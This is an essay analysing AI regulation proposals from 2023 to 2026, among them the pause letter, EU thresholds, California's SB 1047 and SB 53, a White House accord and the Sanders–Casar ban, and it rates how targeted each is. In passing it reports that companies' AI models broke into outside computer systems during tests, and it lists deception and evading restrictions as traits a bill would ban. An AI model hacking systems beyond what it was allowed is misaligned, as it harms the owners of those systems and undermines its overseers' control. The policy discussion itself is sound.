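Governments have had to decide what to do about AI without knowing how likely such a recipe is. Since 2023, campaigners and lawmakers have proposed pauses, licences, published safety plans, outside audits and a permanent ban. Accelerationists have charged that most of these would lead to stasis, and the charge fits some much better than others. A measure is targeted if it specifies its hazard, has an observable trigger, can be reversed by the authorities and leaves other work unrestricted. A few of these proposals meet nearly all four conditions, and one fails most of them.

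### A six-month pause and a licence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter that more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to step in if the companies did not act quickly. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a later bill to prohibit new AI data centres, quotes these terms. None of the leading companies paused, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, started an AI company that year.

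The letter proposed a short pause and exempted smaller systems, but its trigger was poor because nobody had a unit for measuring a model's power, and a company cannot test a model before training it. The letter also listed very different dangers, from propaganda and lost jobs to machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", so no single safeguard could have shown that it was safe to start again. A later statement, which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. This statement names a clearer hazard but has no time limit, so a stubborn minority of scientists could prolong the prohibition for decades, which is what Hanson feared about the long reflection.

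Licensing had powerful supporters for a while. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for advanced general-purpose models. Congress enacted neither proposal, and participants in the workshops Helen Toner helped run had already judged licensing unworkable. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required much less. Companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

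Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in 2025 with a bill that would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The programme would try to break each model's safeguards and draw up plans for extreme cases, possibly including nationalisation. According to Congress Docket, the bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the energy secretary could change that definition only with Congress's approval. An outdated threshold would therefore remain in force unless Congress made time to approve a new one. The bill's list of adverse incidents begins with fairly specific ones, loss of control and attacks on essential services, but it also includes "significant erosion of civil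 liberties or markets", which is vague enough to cover much of ordinary politics.

### Europe's threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly regulates uses. High-risk applications must pass rigorous tests before companies may sell them, while low-risk ones face lighter disclosure rules, according to *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) from AEI, a free-market think tank. AEI argues that this approach suits older AI systems better than language models, and would prefer case-by-case rules for particular applications. Such rules could work for software that sorts job applicants, but Kaivanto's doubts about general-purpose models apply here too, because someone who wants a model's help with a virus will not register that use.

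European legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act after ChatGPT became popular. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Act gave the Commission power, from August 2026, to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

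The Act defines systemic risk so broadly that it includes negative effects on society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to show companies how to comply, narrows this to four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A developer does not need a licence before release and can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold without a new law. These features make the rules fairly close to a targeted measure, though a company that ignores the code has to work out for itself what "systemic" means.

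The Commission's best-known cost estimate does not cover these duties, because it dates from 2021, before legislators added rules for the largest models. The Commission calculated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus several thousand euros for outside checks.

### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The bill aimed to prevent mass casualties from weapons such as engineered viruses, and cyberattacks or crimes by a largely autonomous AI that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, hire an outside auditor every year and not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Governor Gavin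 Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because small specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

SB 1047 was one of the better proposals by the four conditions. Its weakness was the word "unreasonable", because developers would not have known what it covered until a court ruled. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected more fundamentally that estimates of AI catastrophe are too uncertain to justify restricting anyone. Tokson (2024) replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments regulate pandemics and the climate without exact probabilities. He argued that when a technology carries a real chance of catastrophe, governments should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He considered SB 1047 a small step in the right direction.

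Tokson wrote that most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more. In the largest survey of the time, however, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put it that high, depending on the wording of the question. His rule is the maximin rule that Gardiner defended, which is persuasive only when precaution requires giving up little. It therefore supports SB 1047, which mostly required plans and audits, much better than it supports a halt to AI research.

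A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within a day if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model.

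SB 53 meets all four conditions and resembles the disclosure rules that Toner found compatible with Postrel's dynamism. But it requires very little. A company could publish a poor plan, follow it and break no law until something went wrong.

### Overriding the states

Companies objected less to any one of these laws than to the prospect of 50 different state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an order to protect AI companies from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that varying state laws create. The order set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states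 with the loss of federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so whether SB 53 survives depends on judges and Congress.

Dynamists ought to be divided about overriding state AI laws. Fifty conflicting rulebooks would burden small companies most, but Somin's case for competition among governments applies to states too, and California's legislators learned from their own failed bill. Replacing the state laws with a federal rule would at least leave one rule in force, whereas the ten-year moratorium would have removed good and bad state laws alike without replacing them.

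The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. According to Newsday, a June 2026 executive order lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees.

### An accord the companies police themselves

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. The accord followed several cases in which the companies' models broke into outside computer systems during tests. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

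1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

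The accord lists specific hazards, does not restrict other work and is easy to reverse because it creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It is hardly a step towards stasis, and the more serious worry is that it will achieve nothing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report of the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is correct, the first two layers can fail when managers ignore them, and the accord then depends on the auditor and the board. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

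The companies and the president's AI task force agreed the first deadlines on 3 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the deadlines cover four central goals of the "nonbinding" accord. The companies must hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) puts the deadlines for control standards and board reviews in January. Some auditors will therefore start work before the standards they are supposed to check are settled. The companies also choose and pay the auditors. Credit-rating agencies had the same arrangement before 2008, and they gave excellent ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed.

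### A ban written in terms of what AI could do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far more restrictive bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, six days before the accord. According to an early summary, the bill would outlaw any system that could match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison, and Sanders and Casar compared them to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty".

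The introduced bill is slightly narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system must now beat human performance in most domains or tasks, not merely match it. The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which a summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

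The condition for ending the pause has little to do with danger. By refusing to pay for the last few hundred staff, a hostile Congress could prolong the pause even after researchers had solved the safety problem. The pause would end with the problem unsolved if Congress hired everyone quickly and the department wrote weak rules.

The bill's list of forbidden traits is its weakest part. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the magazine that Postrel once edited, points out that the bill defines a "precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of them. They include the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and get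 around restrictions to hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that existing models could already automate research and hack into computers, so by their own account it would ban products that people use today.

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and ignores it. Here, the risk would be that a program has a trait that could lead to a system capable of harm. A researcher testing a coding assistant would find it very hard to know whether the work was reckless. A program that bluffs at poker also deceives humans, although a court might decide that its bluffing could not lead to superintelligence.

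Some of these drafting problems are easy to fix. Congress could delete "could lead to" and specify a test result for each trait, such as a model reliably guiding novices through making a pathogen. Casar now talks about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. That would target a much narrower hazard, but the present bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. A workable trigger might be a company letting AI choose, run and approve its research without human review. Inspectors could check for this in the company's records.

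Gary Marcus, who criticised Andreessen's manifesto for ignoring regulation's successes, also opposes the ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a post published before the bill's text, Marcus (2026) supported an AI agency and accepted that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary, but he rejected a permanent ban by one country alone. The bill does require the government to seek agreements with other countries, but its domestic ban would apply before any were reached.

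Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Unless it passes in the next few weeks, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Thresholds that age

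Most of these rules use computing power to decide whom they cover, because companies can count operations before they know what a model will do. Cheaper hardware is one of two kinds of progress that make the count a worse guide every year. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training with 10^25 operations, the European threshold, then takes about seven million chip-hours and costs $14 million. When the rent falls to 20 cents an hour, the same training costs $1.4 million, so a rule written for a few very large companies gradually covers small ones. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold.

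SB 1047 would have had the opposite problem, because it also required that a model cost over $100 million to train. At $2 per GPU-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, so the law would have applied. At $1, they cost about $69 million, and an equally powerful model would have been exempt.

The other kind of progress is in methods. Researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, below even the European threshold. Companies can also make a model more capable after its main training by letting it work longer on each answer.

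Dean Ball, who led the writing of Trump's AI Action Plan before moving to a think tank, prefers to regulate companies. In an interview with Wiblin, he suggested covering those whose research and development spending exceeds a threshold. Firms can deduct that spending from tax, so they keep careful records and have a reason to overstate it. Regulators would not have to count computing operations, and a firm would stay covered if it changed its methods. But a carmaker also spends billions on research, so regulators would have to separate out the AI part, and the tax deduction gives firms no reason to report that share honestly. The rule would also miss a small group that modified an openly released model.

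A threshold works reasonably well if it is used only to decide whom to ask for a safety plan and test results. The results can then show which models are dangerous, and a mistake only creates some extra paperwork. A threshold works badly when it defines a crime or a ban, because a mistake could stop harmless work or send someone to prison.

### Whether the rules protect large companies

Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $2 billion, but 20 per cent for one with $10 million. Europe's general privacy law, which took effect in 2018, gives some evidence of this. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 per cent, and that the market for those suppliers became about 17 per cent more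 concentrated, with Google doing comparatively well.

SB 53 deals with the problem by exempting smaller developers from most of its duties. A charter system like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill would be much harder on newcomers, since they would need approval before they had anything to sell. Ball's model is open to the same objection. He wants government to supervise AI companies roughly as it supervises banks, with inspectors who look at business practices and tell managers what needs attention, rather than approve each product as it does drugs. American regulators typically approved more than 100 new banks a year before the 2008 financial crisis and hardly any in the years after. Two Federal Reserve economists attributed at least three-quarters of that fall to low interest rates and a weak economy, so tighter supervision was probably not the main cause, though it may have contributed.

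### Ball's case for small steps

Ball puts the chance of some form of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent and regards AI-assisted bioweapons as a real threat. But he worries about path dependency, because early rules are hard to change once institutions and companies have grown up around them. For example, a law aimed at rogue AI might suppress open models, which might turn out to be what stops a few companies from gaining far too much power. He also expects industries to capture any central AI regulator and use it to protect their jobs, and he sees existing laws that restrict AI therapists as a sign that this has begun.

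Ball therefore favours steps that would help in almost any future, including transparency, whistleblower protection, DNA screening and better monitoring of disease. Many of the same technical fixes would make chatbots safer for suicidal teenagers, so they would be worth having even without the threat of catastrophe. Ball accepts that each step will miss some threats. If DNA firms screen every order of 50 letters or more, a determined criminal can order pieces of 49 and join them together. Monitoring and vaccines then have to deal with whatever gets through. He thinks a government determined to stop every such person would have to intrude massively into private life.

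This is probably the best position available to a dynamist who takes catastrophe seriously, and Ball concedes that markets and insurance may not deal efficiently with very rare disasters. Its weakness is timing. Ball believes democratic governments should mostly react to problems, as he did when "reasoning" models led him to support SB 53 after opposing SB 1047. But OpenAI released the first of those models in September 2024, and SB 53 took effect almost 16 months later. That delay was harmless because the models served as a warning without causing a disaster, but a slow reaction would be much more harmful if the first clear evidence of danger were an epidemic.

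### Closing only one gate

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute behind the 2023 letter, thinks small steps are not enough but that a halt can still be narrow. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he proposes to close the "Gates" only to full artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which combine high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence. He would carefully manage systems that combine two of these features. He would allow an auction program, which acts on its own but does only one thing; AlphaGo, which is highly intelligent but only plays the board game Go; and a small language model, which is general but neither very capable nor autonomous.

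He argues that the permitted systems, which he calls Tool AI, could supply nearly everything people want. He says biologists with powerful tools can speed up medicine without "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". Protein models are evidence for this, since one of the largest, ESM3, used only about 10^24 operations in 2024, a tenth of the amount that would trigger the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. Casar also says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs. A narrow halt might also protect innovation by preventing the kind of accident that leads to much broader rules, as Fukushima did in Japan.

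Aguirre's three-part definition is hard to apply because generality, capability and autonomy all come in degrees, and users can easily add autonomy. His halt would permit a general and highly capable model that only answers questions, but a user could make it autonomous by writing a short program that feeds its answers back as new instructions and connects it to a bank account. Regulators would therefore have to control how people use models as well as how companies train them, or forbid any model that would be dangerous if someone made it autonomous. Aguirre proposes limits on computing power and restrictions on releasing powerful models openly, so his halt would be broader in practice than the definition suggests.

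He admits that cures for disease would arrive later and that this is "a real cost". He answers that if people wait until superintelligence is safe, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. That depends on how long they wait. At the death rate Bostrom cites, more than 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay, or about one in 13 people now alive. A long delay might still be right, especially if future generations count, but "almost everyone" overstates how many people would live to benefit.

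Aguirre thinks the tools he would permit are "probably" manageable if they stay about as powerful as the best systems when he wrote. The best systems have since improved a great deal. A limit that rose with them would not restrict any of them, so his gate also needs fixed tests of what a system can do.

### What enforcement would require

Training a leading model is still hard to hide. A gaming computer that did 5 × 10^13 useful operations a second would need over 6,000 years to perform 10^25 of them, so inspectors could for now concentrate on large data centres. But if the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, it will fall about 4,000-fold in eight years, and the same computer could then train an equally capable model in about 18 months. The trend may not last that long, but anyone designing a permanent ban has to plan for the possibility. Enforcement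 would then require either steadily more intrusive inspection or the kind of controls built into chips that Aguirre and Buterin favour.

A ban on possession is even harder, because enforcing it against open models that people already have would require policing private computers, as Verdon warned. A worldwide ban would also require governments to cooperate, and Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A duty to publish safety plans faces none of these difficulties.

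### Signs that rules have slowed AI

The clearest measured effect comes from a privacy ruling. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work that programmers in Italy and other European countries posted online. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, partly because more Italians began using tools to get around the block.

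Privacy rules have also delayed products. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the European Union in July 2023, months after releasing it in Britain and America, and Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. These delays harmed European users more than they slowed research, because the companies kept developing the models elsewhere.

Evidence about the safety rules is more indirect. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly because the company uses AI in its own research. The European duties and SB 53 were in force for most of the recent period, so they did not stop progress. They may still have slowed it, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without them.

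A better test would look for developers who stay just below a threshold. French employment law becomes stricter when a firm has 50 workers, and economists have found an unusual number of firms with 49. If the European duties were very expensive, developers would have a similar reason to train their models with just under 10^25 operations. The leading developers have gone far above that threshold, which suggests that they find the duties bearable, but smaller developers may have stayed below it to avoid them.

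The table leaves out the attempts to override state laws, because they restrict governments rather than developers.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Mark | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | No leading company complied | Mixed | Short and limited to the most powerful systems, but with no way to measure power and too many hazards |
| Licensing proposals, 2023 | Never enacted | General within AI | Advanced work would depend on prior permission, with no agreed standard for granting it |
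| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Not enacted | Mixed | Tests for some specific dangers, but an open-ended list of harms and a threshold that Congress must approve changing |
| EU duties for the largest models | In force since August 2025 | Mixed, close to targeted | Adjustable threshold and no licence, but a very broad legal definition of risk |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Mixed, close to targeted | Named and measured harms, but an unclear standard of "unreasonable risk" |
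| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Targeted | Defined catastrophes, observable thresholds and no permission needed; may demand too little |
| White House Accord | Signed; auditors due by 31 December | Targeted | Named hazards and easy to reverse; voluntary, and its standards are unfinished |
| Aguirre's gate | Proposal only | Mixed | Leaves most AI free, but autonomy is easy to add and the halt has no fixed end |
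| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced; lapses in January unless passed | General within AI | Forbids traits that current models already have, then requires charters and approval for advanced systems |
| Data centre moratorium bill | Not enacted | General within AI | Stops new buildings whatever the AI inside them would do |
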